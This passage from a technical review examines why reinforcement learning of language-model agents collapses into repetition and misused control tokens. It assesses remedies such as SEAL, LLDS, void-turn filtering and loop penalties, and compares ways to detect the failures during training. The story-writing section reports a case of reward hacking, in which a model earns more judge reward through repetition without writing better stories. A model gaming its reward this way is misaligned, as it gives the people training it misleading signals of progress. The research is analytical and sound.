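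The most striking result comes from a single run. Llama 3.2 1B had collapsed to zero on WebShop when trained with GRPO, but reached 79.69 per cent when the researchers added SEAL. The same model reached 75 per cent with GiGPO and no SEAL, so separating the hidden states was not the only way to avoid the collapse. If GRPO alone fails in only half of such runs, one success with SEAL would be weak evidence that SEAL prevented the collapse.

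SEAL is the only one of these remedies for which the researchers counted repeated sentences. On WebShop, it lowered the sentence duplication ratio for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B with both training algorithms. GPT-4 also gave the text better scores, but the researchers had told it to penalise repetition, so this is hardly independent evidence. They did not count misplaced control tokens in the SEAL runs. For Qwen2.5 7B, the text became less repetitive but the average success rate barely changed, which suggests that repetition was not limiting reward in that case.

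SEAL may not work for the reason its designers had in mind. The interference in their Lemma 3.1 depends on the inner product of hidden states, and a classifier can tell two states apart even when this product is large. The states (0.99, 0.14) and (0.99, −0.14) have an inner product of 0.96, close to the maximum for vectors of length 1, but the sign of the second number separates them. SEAL also cannot separate attempts that begin with the same words, because their hidden states are identical until the texts diverge. Li and colleagues show that entropy spikes became smaller with SEAL, but they don't report whether failures interfered less with successes.

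The benefit could instead come from what the classifier learns. To recognise a success before the attempt ends, it has to predict the outcome from the text so far, much as the second network in PPO does. Learning to make this prediction may give the agent a better representation of its progress. On question answering, SEAL raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 44.4 to 48.4 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from the four sets of questions that require several pieces of evidence, where keeping track of progress matters most. This fits the alternative explanation, but it would also fit the original one if interference is worse in longer attempts.

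### Protecting the likelihood of good attempts

Deng and colleagues act on the falling likelihood directly. Their penalty, LLDS, applies to attempts with an advantage of zero or more. For each token it measures the fall in log-probability since the start of the update:

$$\Delta_k = \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k)$$

It then adds up the falls, but only for actions that have become less probable as a whole:

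$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLDS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{actions}} \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k \Delta_k > 0\Big]\sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k)$$

*N* is the number of tokens in the protected attempts, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a shopping agent searches for "waterproof boots" in a successful attempt. An update lowers the probability of "waterproof" from 50 to 40 per cent and raises that of "boots" from 80 to 90 per cent. The probability of the whole query falls from 40 to 36 per cent, so the penalty applies and includes the fall in log-probability for "waterproof", which is 0.22. If "boots" had risen from 60 to 90 per cent, the whole query would have become more probable and the penalty would not apply.

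Deng and colleagues added this loss to GRPO as a penalty with weight λ and varied λ when training the three-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5. Training collapsed at about step 200 without the penalty and at about step 220 with a weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.2, it was still stable at step 500, where the plot ends. These results are better evidence than a single comparison with and without the penalty, because the smaller weight delayed the collapse and the larger one prevented it.

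The penalty also stabilised all four Qwen2.5 models that had collapsed under ordinary GRPO. The table gives their average accuracy over seven sets of questions:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruction-tuned | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The GRPO figures come from the *Search-R1* paper and are for the best checkpoint before each collapse. The gains therefore reflect, at least in part, what the agents learned by training for longer. They do not measure the damage done by the collapse.

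Although LLDS prevented collapse, the three-billion-parameter base model still made only one search per question. Deng and colleagues then weakened the penalty on final-answer tokens so that training could more easily lower the probability of premature answers. The agent began to make more than two searches per question, and its accuracy rose from 36.0 to 44.0 per cent.

The dose test shows that the penalty matters, but not that falling likelihood was the original cause. LLDS also protects failed attempts when every attempt in their group gets the same reward, because each then has an advantage of zero. It therefore partly limits changes to the policy in general, much like the KL penalty, which had a weight of only 0.001 in these runs. Deng and colleagues did not test whether a stronger KL penalty would have worked as well.

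LLDS is also a fairly weak constraint. At the start of the first update on a batch, the old and new policies are the same, so Δ<sub>*k*</sub> is zero for every token and the penalty has no effect. With two updates per batch, it can affect only the second.

Deng and colleagues did not count repeated sentences or format errors in the LLDS runs. Their two examples of successful attempts contain none of the nonsense seen near collapse. In one, the agent identifies endometriosis after its first search, then searches for "painful and incurable endometriosis" and "incurable endometriosis" before answering. As printed, one of its turns also opens a thinking marker and never closes it. This may be a typo, but it illustrates why a stable reward curve cannot replace a count of marker errors.

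### Adding correct examples

Hao and colleagues, who blame a lack of supervision over the structure of tool calls, compared several ways of giving the model correct examples:

- In **fine-tuning before reinforcement learning**, the model first imitates correct trajectories and then trains with GRPO.
- In **mixed groups**, the researchers replace one of the eight attempts at each task with a correct trajectory.
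- In **hinted groups**, the model sees a hint for two of the eight attempts, and the researchers remove the hint before the update.
- In **interleaved training on errors**, stages of reinforcement learning alternate with stages of fine-tuning on the correct solutions to tasks that the model failed in every attempt.
- **Interleaved training with reflections** adds written analyses of the model's attempts, which GPT-5-mini produces.

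The table gives average scores on BFCL-V3, out of 100, at the end of training:

| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO only | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 16.75 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| Mixed groups | 1.5 | 0 |
| Hinted groups | 0 | 0.75 |
| Interleaved, errors | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| Interleaved, errors and reflections | 25.75 | 19.5 |

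Only interleaved training worked for both models. Fine-tuning before GRPO protected Qwen2.5, but GRPO then raised its score by just half a point. Qwen3 ended at zero after the same sequence, which Hao and colleagues attribute to the lack of thinking markers in its fine-tuning examples.

Fine-tuning may also account for much of the success of interleaved training. On Qwen3, interleaved training with reflections finished slightly below fine-tuning alone. On Qwen2.5 it finished nine points above, but the reflections added a lot of extra teaching. For each failure, GPT-5-mini was prompted to invent three to five similar situations and write the correct tool calls for them in Qwen's native format. Training on the same solutions and reflections without reinforcement learning would show how much the alternation contributed.

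The schedule may have helped too. Qwen2.5's reinforcement learning came in stages of 50, 100 and 150 steps, and Qwen3's in stages of 50, 50 and 100. The runs with GRPO alone had 300 uninterrupted steps, but neither of these models did, and Qwen3 had only 200 steps in total. Fine-tuning could have repaired the format before each breakdown was complete, without removing the cause.

Mixed groups failed even though every group contained a perfect example. When the model's own seven attempts at a task all fail, the correct trajectory receives an advantage of +2.65 and each failure receives −0.38. In a group of eight failures, all the advantages would be zero, so adding the example makes training suppress seven attempts that it would otherwise have left alone. This could do more harm if failures share correct steps with successes, as they did in Deng and colleagues' search runs. Hao and colleagues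 themselves point to the rapid shift in the model's outputs, since the KL divergence was much higher than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Hints create a different problem because the model sees the hint when it writes an attempt, but the update calculates the attempt's probability without the hint. The learning rates also differed. Fine-tuning used 10<sup>−5</sup>, while the examples in mixed groups had to share the rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> used for reinforcement learning. These results are therefore evidence against two ways of adding examples, but they do not show that examples and rewards can never be combined in one update.

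All the successful methods had a cost, which appeared when Hao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 on the unseen tools of ACEBench:

| Training | BFCL-V3 | ACEBench, native format | ACEBench, its own format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.00 |
| Fine-tuning only | 16.75 | 24.1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.25 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Mixed groups | 1.5 | 23.2 | 25.75 |
| Interleaved, errors | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
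| Interleaved, errors and reflections | 25.75 | 25.8 | 12.00 |

The best agent on BFCL-V3 scored less than half as high as the untrained model in the unfamiliar format. It also lost about six points in the native format, so the damage extended beyond its ability to handle different markers. An agent whose tools change after training could perform worse than if it had never been trained.

The model trained on mixed groups scored only 1.5 on BFCL-V3 but 23.2 on ACEBench in the same native format, so it could still write valid calls. A score near zero on multi-turn tasks therefore does not always mean that an agent can no longer use its control tokens correctly.

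Hao and colleagues plotted the four output states for the runs with GRPO alone and for the Qwen3 run that began with fine-tuning, but not for interleaved training. The agent with interleaved training solved a quarter of the tasks, which requires valid calls, so its outputs cannot all have collapsed. Polluted text could still have been common in the other three quarters.

### Dropping attempts that break down

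In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained base versions of Qwen2.5 to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code over several turns. They noticed that attempts often failed after a "void turn", which contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Typical examples are unfinished code, repetitive text and a turn that ends too early, so the definition covers both signs discussed in this report. They left every attempt with a void turn out of the training update.

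Like Deng and colleagues, they blame the unfamiliar text that tools return, which leads the model to sample unlikely tokens. These tokens stay in its context and make the next turn even stranger. In one attempt plotted in the paper, token probabilities were high in the first turn, fell in parts of the second and third, and were extremely low in the fourth, where the output was nonsense. Training with a single turn, in which the model never reads a tool's output, was stable.

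Unlikely tokens then harm the update in two ways. The first is an exploding gradient. For a token *c* with advantage *A*, the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores for the next token has a size proportional to

$$\rho\,|A|\,\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where ρ is the probability ratio and *P* is the policy's distribution over next tokens. If there are two options and the model picks the one with a probability of 90 per cent, the square root is 0.14. If it picks one with a probability of 0.01 per cent, the square root is 1.41, ten times as large. It cannot exceed √2, however, so a true explosion has to come from ρ. GRPO does not limit this ratio from above when the advantage is negative. If other changes in the update raise a penalised token's probability from 0.01 to 1 per cent, ρ is 100.

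The second harm, which Deng and colleagues also found, is that when an attempt fails in a late turn, GRPO penalises the good turns before it. According to Xue and colleagues, this teaches the model to answer in a single turn instead of working over several.

They compared the void-turn filter with several alternatives for the seven-billion-parameter model. The table gives the best scores within 1,000 steps on AIME24, a set of competition problems, and MATH500:

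| Training | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Filter for the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Filter for the highest probability ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the attempt in the update | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Drop attempts with void turns | 50.5 | 88.4 |

The second and third rows don't fit the explanation well. These filters target the tokens suspected of causing the trouble, yet gradients still exploded and scores hardly improved. Xue and colleagues argue that the thresholds are difficult to tune and that the filters don't correct the misplaced blame. The fourth row supports the point about blame, because stopping early prevented further nonsense but the update still penalised the good turns.

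How strongly the failed filters count against the theory depends on what they removed. The paper describes them as masking tokens in one place and as filtering whole trajectories in another. If they masked only tokens, their failure is less surprising, because Tian and colleagues also found that leaving out only the extreme tokens did not prevent collapse. If they removed whole trajectories, the unlikely tokens probably were not the main problem.

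Deng and colleagues object that this explanation, like the mismatch explanation, doesn't account for PPO's greater stability. They add that it doesn't show where the unlikely attempts come from.

Xue and colleagues report scores, gradients, response lengths and numbers of turns, but not how often the agents repeated sentences or ended turns too early. Their filter neither rewards nor penalises the attempts it drops, so it doesn't teach an agent to avoid these errors. An example from the trained seven-billion-parameter model contains a void turn followed by incoherent phrases such as "triangle holds hold altitude relation contractive step". Training can therefore be stable while the agent still produces some degenerate text.

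These experiments also help separate collapse from the misuse of special tokens. The researchers used no chat template and introduced each tool result with ordinary words, to avoid markers that a base model has rarely seen. Unfiltered training was unstable anyway, so this kind of failure evidently does not require special tool-call tokens, although an early end-of-sequence token can still cut a turn short.

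Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the filter would need a different rule for many other agents. For example, when a BFCL-V3 agent correctly asks the user for a missing password, its turn contains neither a tool call nor a final answer, so the rule, applied literally, would discard the attempt.

### What a successful remedy proves

If a remedy stabilises training, something it changed matters to that run, but its designers may not have identified the right cause. LLDS and the void-turn filter come from different theories but can change the balance of an update in similar ways. In a group with two successes and six failures, where three of the failures contain void turns, the eight advantages normally sum to zero. If the software calculates them first and then drops the three void attempts, the remaining five sum to +1.73, so the update tends to make attempts more probable. LLDS pushes the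 update in the same direction by resisting any fall in the likelihood of the successes.

The void-turn filter has more than one published explanation. The abstract of another version of *SimpleTIR*, on the NeurIPS website, describes the same filter but attributes the problem to harmful negative samples, which is closer to the theories behind SEAL and LLDS. Two of the paper's researchers, Yingru Li and Qian Liu, also co-wrote the post, published the same month, in which Liu and colleagues attributed collapse to the mismatch between sampling and training software. These causes could all operate together, but the filter's success does not show how much each contributes.

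Smaller updates raise the same difficulty. *Beyond Precision* stabilises training by adjusting the learning rate and attributes the benefit to reduced mismatch. Smaller updates would also slow the fall in likelihood and reduce the effect of interference, so nearly every theory predicts that they would help.

How much a remedy appears to help also depends on how badly training fails without it, which can vary even when the model and task are nearly the same. Li and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to answer questions with a search engine, and tested it on the same seven sets of questions. In Li and colleagues' study, ordinary GRPO averaged 45.2 per cent, and SEAL raised this to 46.8. In Deng and colleagues' study, ordinary GRPO collapsed, and LLDS reached 48.3 per cent with the instruction-tuned model. Li and colleagues used twice the learning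 rate, yet their untreated run did better, so a high learning rate alone does not explain the difference.

A stronger test would try the remedies on the same unstable run, with several repeats, and measure every suspected cause each time. If LLDS works the way its designers propose, likelihood should recover before entropy and gradients. If the void-turn filter works only because it removes failures, dropping the same number of randomly chosen failures should work just as well. Counting repeated sentences and misplaced markers in the same runs would show whether the text recovers along with the reward.

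## Reports from larger training runs

Most experiments described so far used models with seven billion parameters or fewer. Developers of larger models have also encountered repetition and format errors, and they describe in technical reports what they changed in response. These reports are weaker evidence than controlled experiments because they mainly document a finished model. Developers choose which failed runs to mention and often change several things before the next run, so it can be hard to tell which change helped.

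Three of these reports date from 2025: *rStar2-Agent*, *MiniMax-M1* and *MiroMind-M1* (Li, Xiao and colleagues). A smaller study, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), describes a case where the reward itself may encourage repetition.

| Report | Change | Comparison with a run without the change |
|---|---|---|
| *rStar2-Agent* | Discard attempts that are too long | Described, but no curves |
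| *rStar2-Agent* | Filter out repetitive successes | Described, but no curves |
| *rStar2-Agent* | Favour successes with few errors | Yes |
| *MiroMind-M1* | Subtract a penalty for loops from the reward | Yes, for the smaller model |
| *MiniMax-M1* | Stop generation when the model loops | None |
| Motwani and colleagues | Compare stories in pairs and add criteria gradually | Yes |

### Discarding attempts that are too long

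In *rStar2-Agent*, Microsoft Research trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. Training took 510 steps, or about a week on 64 GPUs. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and there was no KL penalty.

An attempt that reaches the length limit has no final answer, so it receives a reward of 0 even if its reasoning was sound. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards such attempts before the update so that training doesn't punish good but slow reasoning. When the Microsoft developers tried this, the share of over-long attempts rose. They suspect that many of these attempts were repetitive and that removing the penalty left nothing in training to discourage the repetition.

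Suppose that four of eight attempts give the correct answer, two give a wrong one, and two repeat a sentence until they reach the limit. The advantages are then:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Repetition up to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all eight attempts | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Discard the over-long attempts | +0.71 | −1.41 | No effect |

After discarding, the wrong answers receive a larger penalty and the loops receive none. With the penalty, the share of over-long attempts still rose above 10 per cent several times early in training but fell again within a few steps.

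The developers did not publish counts of repetition in these attempts, and another explanation is possible. If reaching the limit carries no penalty, training no longer discourages long reasoning of any kind, so attempts could grow longer without becoming more repetitive. Measuring the sentence duplication ratio of the over-long attempts would distinguish between the two explanations.

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze makes a more general argument against discarding attempts. Users do not usually filter a model's outputs by length or repetition, so a model trained only on filtered attempts has learned from a different set of outputs than its users will see.

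Even so, some developers of search agents exclude certain over-long failures because training on every failure had made their policies collapse. SimpleTIR also stabilised training by dropping attempts that contained void turns. These results need not conflict, because discarding bad attempts can protect a run from harmful updates without correcting the bad habit.

### Repetition that helps the agent

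The Microsoft developers also tried to reduce repetition in successful attempts. Their filter detected repeated n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive words or tokens) and made successes that contained them less likely to enter the update, but reasoning scores fell. The developers examined the flagged attempts and found that some of the repetition was useful, such as two similar tool calls with different inputs to verify a result.

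For example, an agent that counts the ways to colour a three-by-three grid might run almost the same program on a two-by-two grid, where it can check the answer by hand. The two programs would share most of their n-grams, but *PaperGuide*'s rule would not flag them because their parameters differ.

### Favouring clean successes

The method that the developers kept, Resample on Correct, changes which successes the model learns from and leaves the reward alone. The software generates 32 attempts at each problem and uses 16 of them. It keeps a random half of the failures. It also keeps half of the successes, but favours those with a low penalty score:

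$$p_{\text{total}} = p_{\text{err}} + p_{\text{format}}$$

$$p_{\text{err}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if there are no tool calls} \\ \dfrac{\text{failed tool calls}}{\text{all tool calls}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$p_{\text{format}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n = 0 \\ \min\left(1, \dfrac{n-1}{T}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *n* is the number of markers that open a final answer, and *T* is the number of turns. A correct attempt should have exactly one marker. The developers had seen attempts that gave an answer and then started reasoning again, which often led to repetition. Counting answer markers therefore detects some attempts that both misuse control tokens and repeat sentences.

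An attempt's chance of selection is inversely proportional to its penalty score. Suppose a successful attempt has five turns, two answer markers and four tool calls, one of which fails. Its score is 0.25 for the failed call plus 0.20 for the extra answer marker, or 0.45. With only one answer marker, it would score 0.25 and have 1.8 times the weight in the selection. An attempt without errors scores zero, so the software presumably adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

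For comparison, the developers trained with ordinary GRPO for 300 steps, with the other settings unchanged. In these runs, the share of failed tool calls within successful attempts fell at first, then levelled off at about 10 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model and 15 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With Resample on Correct, this share kept falling, accuracy on two sets of competition problems was higher throughout training, and responses were shorter.

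This supports the idea that bad habits persist because training reinforces successful attempts that contain them, which is how Li, Im and Li explain repetition that outlasts an entropy eruption. However, most of the evidence concerns tool errors in general, which include bugs in the Python code and programs that run too long as well as malformed calls. If the developers counted errors only in the attempts they had selected, part of the fall in errors would result from the selection itself. The method also had twice as many attempts to choose from as ordinary GRPO.

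Reinforcement learning only slightly reduced the finished model's ability to call other functions, lowering its score on version 3 of the Berkeley benchmark from 63.1 to 60.8. The scores of Hao and colleagues' models fell almost to zero on tasks from the same benchmark, but those models were much smaller. The Microsoft model had also trained on 165,000 examples of function calls before reinforcement learning.

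### Collapse after the best checkpoint

Accuracy peaked at step 510. When the developers continued training, both the policy and the reward collapsed. They tried five kinds of fix:

- raising the sampling temperature to 1.2
- allowing longer responses
- allowing up to 20 turns with tools instead of 10
- raising the upper clipping limit
- resetting the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients.

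None of them worked. The developers suspect the model had reached the limit of the reasoning ability it acquired before reinforcement learning. Such a limit could explain why accuracy stopped rising, but it does not explain why the model then got worse.

Most of these fixes gave the model more freedom to explore or more room to work. The developers do not mention restoring the KL penalty, lowering the learning rate or checking for a mismatch between the sampling and training software, so the failure of their fixes provides little evidence about whether falling likelihood, interference or mismatch caused the collapse. The developers also do not describe the failing model's output, so it is unclear whether the collapse was linked to repeated sentences or misplaced markers.

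### Penalising loops

Li, Xiao and colleagues put repetition directly into the reward. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems without tools. Their penalty *f<sub>i</sub>* is the share of a response's tokens that lie inside a repeating loop, and they subtract it from the reward before comparing attempts:

$$A_i = \frac{(r_i - f_i) - \mathrm{mean}(r - f)}{\mathrm{std}(r - f)}$$

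Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A failed response of 10,000 tokens that starts to loop after 4,000 tokens and never stops receives a penalty of 0.6. In a group with four successes and three ordinary failures, its advantage is −1.70, compared with −0.70 for an ordinary failure and +0.95 for a success. The WebShop penalty for a malformed action had far less effect in such mixed groups, because it was only 1 per cent of the reward for success.

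The algorithm leaves out problems on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This prevents it from magnifying small penalties when all attempts fail, but it also means a loop receives no penalty if the model never solves the problem.

Training the seven-billion-parameter model was more stable with the penalty than without it, judging by scores on two sets of competition problems. However, this was a single comparison, and Li, Xiao and colleagues did not report how often the model repeated itself in either run. It is also unclear how the penalty affected the longest loops. The report describes over-long responses in one place as failures with zero reward, but elsewhere it describes the first stage of the seven-billion-parameter run as discarding them, in which case the penalty would have had no effect on them.

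The 32-billion-parameter model gave shorter responses than Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, a similar model from another developer. Li, Xiao and colleagues credit the combination of the repetition penalty, a more accurate program for checking answers, and a length limit that rose in stages. The two models also had different training data, so this comparison does not show how much the penalty contributed.

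A penalty also has little effect if the fault is rare. If 1 per cent of responses to a typical prompt contain a loop, 92 per cent of groups of eight responses contain none. Some developers therefore add a late stage of training on prompts that are especially likely to trigger repetition or format errors. If a quarter of the responses to such a prompt contain a loop, 90 per cent of groups contain at least one.

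### Stopping loops early

The *MiniMax-M1* developers stopped loops instead of penalising them. They trained their model for three weeks on 512 GPUs, on tasks that included mathematics, programming and repairing software. Complex prompts sometimes led to extremely long, repetitive responses, whose large gradients threatened to destabilise training.

The developers' software stops generation when 3,000 consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. This method relies on tokens becoming very predictable inside a loop, an effect Chen and Wang later measured in other models. Searching for repeated strings did not work well because the patterns varied too much.

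This rule should rarely interrupt ordinary prose. Even if each token independently had a 99 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that all the tokens in a particular stretch of 3,000 would do so is about one in 12 trillion. A coding agent that copies a long file might trigger the rule, though, because most of the text is predictable. The rule also misses short repetitions, so it could not have stopped a response in Li, Im and Li's runs, which allowed only 512 tokens per step.

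Loops might produce large gradients because the small contributions of many tokens add up. If the model is choosing between two tokens, one with a probability of 99 per cent contributes only about a hundredth as much to the gradient as an extremely unlikely one. But 3,000 such tokens that all push the parameters in the same direction would together match 30 unlikely tokens. The large gradients could also come from unlikely tokens just before the loop.

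The developers say the rule prevented instability and sped up generation, but they show no run without it. They had also made other changes to stabilise training. Reward did not grow until they calculated the model's output layer at higher numerical precision, which raised the correlation between the probabilities from the sampling and training software from 0.987 to 0.997. They also changed the optimiser's settings and replaced GRPO's clipping rule. They tested the new clipping rule separately, but on a different model, Qwen2.5-32B.

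### When the reward favours repetition

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that rewarding mathematics solutions for their format and length, instead of their correctness, did not lead to lasting repetition, although a reward for length might be expected to encourage it. Repetition was measured as the longest passage that occurred more than once in a response. It was high at first, mainly because the model repeated the command that marks a final answer. This problem disappeared after about 15 steps, and repetition then fell sharply and stayed low. Repetition followed much the same course in a model rewarded for correct answers.

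Motwani and colleagues found an increase in repetition when they trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories. With the ordinary method, a language-model judge scores each story against a rubric, a list of criteria such as a coherent plot or believable characters. None of the 13 criteria mentions repetition. As training continued, the reward rose steadily, but the trained model's win rate against the original did not consistently improve.

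Their own method makes two changes. The judge compares stories in pairs instead of giving each one a score, and the rubric starts with one criterion and gains another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always has half of the total weight once there are at least two. Both methods affected repetition:

| Model | N-gram repetition score | Final entropy as a share of initial entropy | Wins against the original model |
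|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.51 | – | – |
| After ordinary rubric training | 13.58 | 73% | 57.5% |
| After training with the new method | 7.52 | 93% | 73.9% |

The model with ordinary rubric training also inserted meaningless symbols into some stories. In one, the words "had covered small-town oddities for", describing a character, are followed by a string of underscores and punctuation. The symbols interrupt otherwise normal prose, as misplaced control tokens do, but they are not control tokens, because the task involved no tools.

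Motwani and colleagues treat the repetition as a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better. They suggest that the model exploits a judge that is insensitive to repetition. But a judge that merely ignores repetition would not favour it. Their own mathematics makes the difference clear. If the policy π writes two stories and the judge picks one, the expected gain in quality over a single story is

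$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \mu(\pi)\,\nu(\pi)$$

where μ is the average difference in quality between two stories. The factor ν is how far the judge's chance of picking the better story exceeds one half, with more weight on pairs that differ greatly. In an idealised version of training with pairwise rewards, a small update changes average quality in proportion to this gap.

Suppose two stories are identical except that one repeats several sentences. A judge that ignores repetition picks each story half the time, so ν is zero for this pair and training favours neither. If the judge picks the repetitive story 60 per cent of the time, ν is −0.1 and training makes the stories worse by favouring repetition.

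The published scores cannot show whether repetition increased because the judge preferred it or as a side effect of falling entropy. Giving the judge copies of the same stories with and without repeated sentences would test the first explanation. Motwani and colleagues also tested pairwise comparison and the gradual rubric separately, but they did not report repetition scores for those runs, so it is unclear which change reduced repetition. This matters for agents because, as they note, developers already use rubric rewards to train agents for long research tasks whose results are hard to check automatically.

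## Detecting the signs during training

Reward can rise while a model's text gets worse, as it did for Motwani and colleagues' story-writing model, so developers have to count repeated sentences and misplaced control tokens directly. Most detectors use little enough compute to run on every attempt, but all of them miss some bad text, and some also flag good text.

### Repeated sentences and phrases

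A program calculates the sentence duplication ratio by splitting a response into sentences and looking for exact matches. Suppose a response has ten sentences and one of them occurs three times. The ratio is 3/10 if every copy counts and 2/10 if only the extra copies do. Li and colleagues' definition would also allow 1/8, because one of the eight different sentences is repeated. Any of these definitions works if it stays the same throughout a run, but a threshold chosen for one would be wrong for the others.

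The count needs one pass through the text, so it takes very little compute. But it misses repeats that aren't identical, such as "They are waterproof" and "They're waterproof", and a program that splits sentences at every period will break "$74.99" at the decimal point.

Counting n-grams, here sequences of *n* consecutive words, avoids the need to find sentence boundaries. A common version is

$$\text{Rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

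In the hiking-boots example, a four-word sentence comes before four copies of a seven-word sentence. The response has 32 words and therefore 29 four-word sequences, of which only 11 are different, so the score is 62 per cent. Short sequences also recur by chance in long texts, so the score tends to rise with length. Comparing responses of similar length reduces this problem.

Chen and Wang used a stricter rule, under which a response contains a loop if a span of at least four tokens occurs at least five times in a row and the copies together cover at least 60 tokens. The hiking-boots response would not count, because it has only four copies. If the repeated sentence were eight tokens long, it would have to occur eight times in a row to count. The rule is suited to detecting text that has become stuck, but not an agent that occasionally repeats itself.

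### When repetition is correct

Suppose a banking agent checks a savings balance, transfers $200 and checks the balance again. The two checks are identical tool calls, and both are useful. If the agent's output contains ten sentences and calls in total, the two checks produce a duplication ratio of 20 per cent, the same as a pointless sentence written twice. *PaperGuide*'s penalty for repeated actions would also subtract 0.1. False alarms of this kind were part of the reason the n-gram filter in *rStar2-Agent* failed.

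One improvement is to count prose and tool calls separately, and to treat a call as repeated only if it also returns the same reply. The detector would then not flag the second balance check, because the balance has changed. It would still flag an agent that keeps walking to the place where it already stands. It would also flag an agent that sensibly checks twice whether a slow program has finished, so the rule reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them.

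Chen and Wang measured what happens when software acts on such alarms automatically. They tested DRY, a widely used text-generation setting that makes a token less probable if it would extend a repetition of earlier text. When users asked for exact repetition, the success rate fell from above 90 per cent to about 10 per cent. Accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems fell by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. A false alarm in a monitoring system does far less harm, since it only wastes the time of whoever reads the sample.

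DRY can also miss loops because it does not match passages across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, an exemption meant to protect formatting. In all 199 loops that DRY failed to stop, the longest stretch without one of these symbols was seven tokens or fewer. Tool calls written in JSON, a standard data format, are full of colons and quotation marks, so a detector with the same exemption could miss an agent that repeats a call endlessly.

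### Compression and truncation

Repetitive text compresses well, which provides another way to measure it. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, used compression to monitor on-policy distillation, a training method in which a student model writes solutions and a stronger teacher model scores every token. They calculated two rates over *N* responses *o<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\text{TruncRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{trunc}(o_i)$$

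$$\text{RepRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,|o_i| > 10{,}000 \;\text{ and }\; \frac{|\text{tail}_i|}{|\text{zlib}(\text{tail}_i)|} > 10\right]$$

The value of trunc(*o<sub>i</sub>*) is 1 if the response reached the length limit before the model ended it. The tail is the last 10,000 characters, and zlib is a standard compression program. A response therefore counts as repetitive if it is long and its tail shrinks more than tenfold. (The paper's own formula requires the tail to be longer than 10,000 characters, which is impossible, so the condition presumably refers to the whole response.)

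The threshold is strict. If ordinary text shrinks to a third of its size and repeated text to almost nothing, the detector flags a loop only when it fills at least about 7,000 of the tail's 10,000 characters.

The researchers trained three pairs of student and teacher models on mathematics problems, and all three runs failed in the same way. While training was healthy, about half of the 1.5-billion-parameter student's attempts were cut off at the length limit, compared with 23 per cent for the seven-billion-parameter students, so no single truncation threshold would suit both sizes. As the runs failed, truncation rose to nearly 100 per cent and repetition rose from close to zero to between 30 and 60 per cent, both within about 30 steps. On held-out problems, both rates jumped at almost the same step that accuracy fell, so monitoring them would confirm a failure but give little warning of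 it.

This failure may not develop as quickly in agents. The teacher's scores favoured repetition, and after the collapse a repetitive token had an average advantage four to nine times that of other tokens. An agent rewarded only for its final result has no such teacher.

The detector would also need changes. Li and colleagues' limit of 512 tokens per step is roughly 2,000 characters, so a rule for responses above 10,000 characters would never apply to a single step. Checking a shorter tail would require a new threshold. The detector should also exclude tool replies, because a shop page that appears twice compresses well whatever the agent writes.

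A falling truncation rate can also be a sign of collapse, because an agent that opens a tool call and immediately ends its turn never reaches the length limit. Logging the share of unusually short turns would catch this failure.

### Checks while the model is writing

The detectors so far examine finished text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TrimR*, look for repetition during generation, in a system that shortens the reasoning of models already in use. Their software calculates a rolling hash, a number that summarises the most recent tokens and is easy to update. For a window of *w* tokens, a typical version is

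$$H_{t+1} = \left(b\,H_t - b^{w}x_{t-w+1} + x_{t+1}\right) \bmod M$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the ID number of token *t*, *b* is a fixed base and *M* is a large number that keeps the result within bounds. Suppose the window is three tokens long, *b* is 10, and the last three IDs are 3, 1 and 4. The hash is 314. If the next token has ID 1, the new hash is 3,140 − 3,000 + 1 = 141, which summarises 1, 4 and 1. When a hash recurs, the same three tokens have probably occurred before.

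The method does only one short calculation for each new token, however long the text already is. But it finds only exact repeats, so it could miss loops as varied as those in *MiniMax-M1*.

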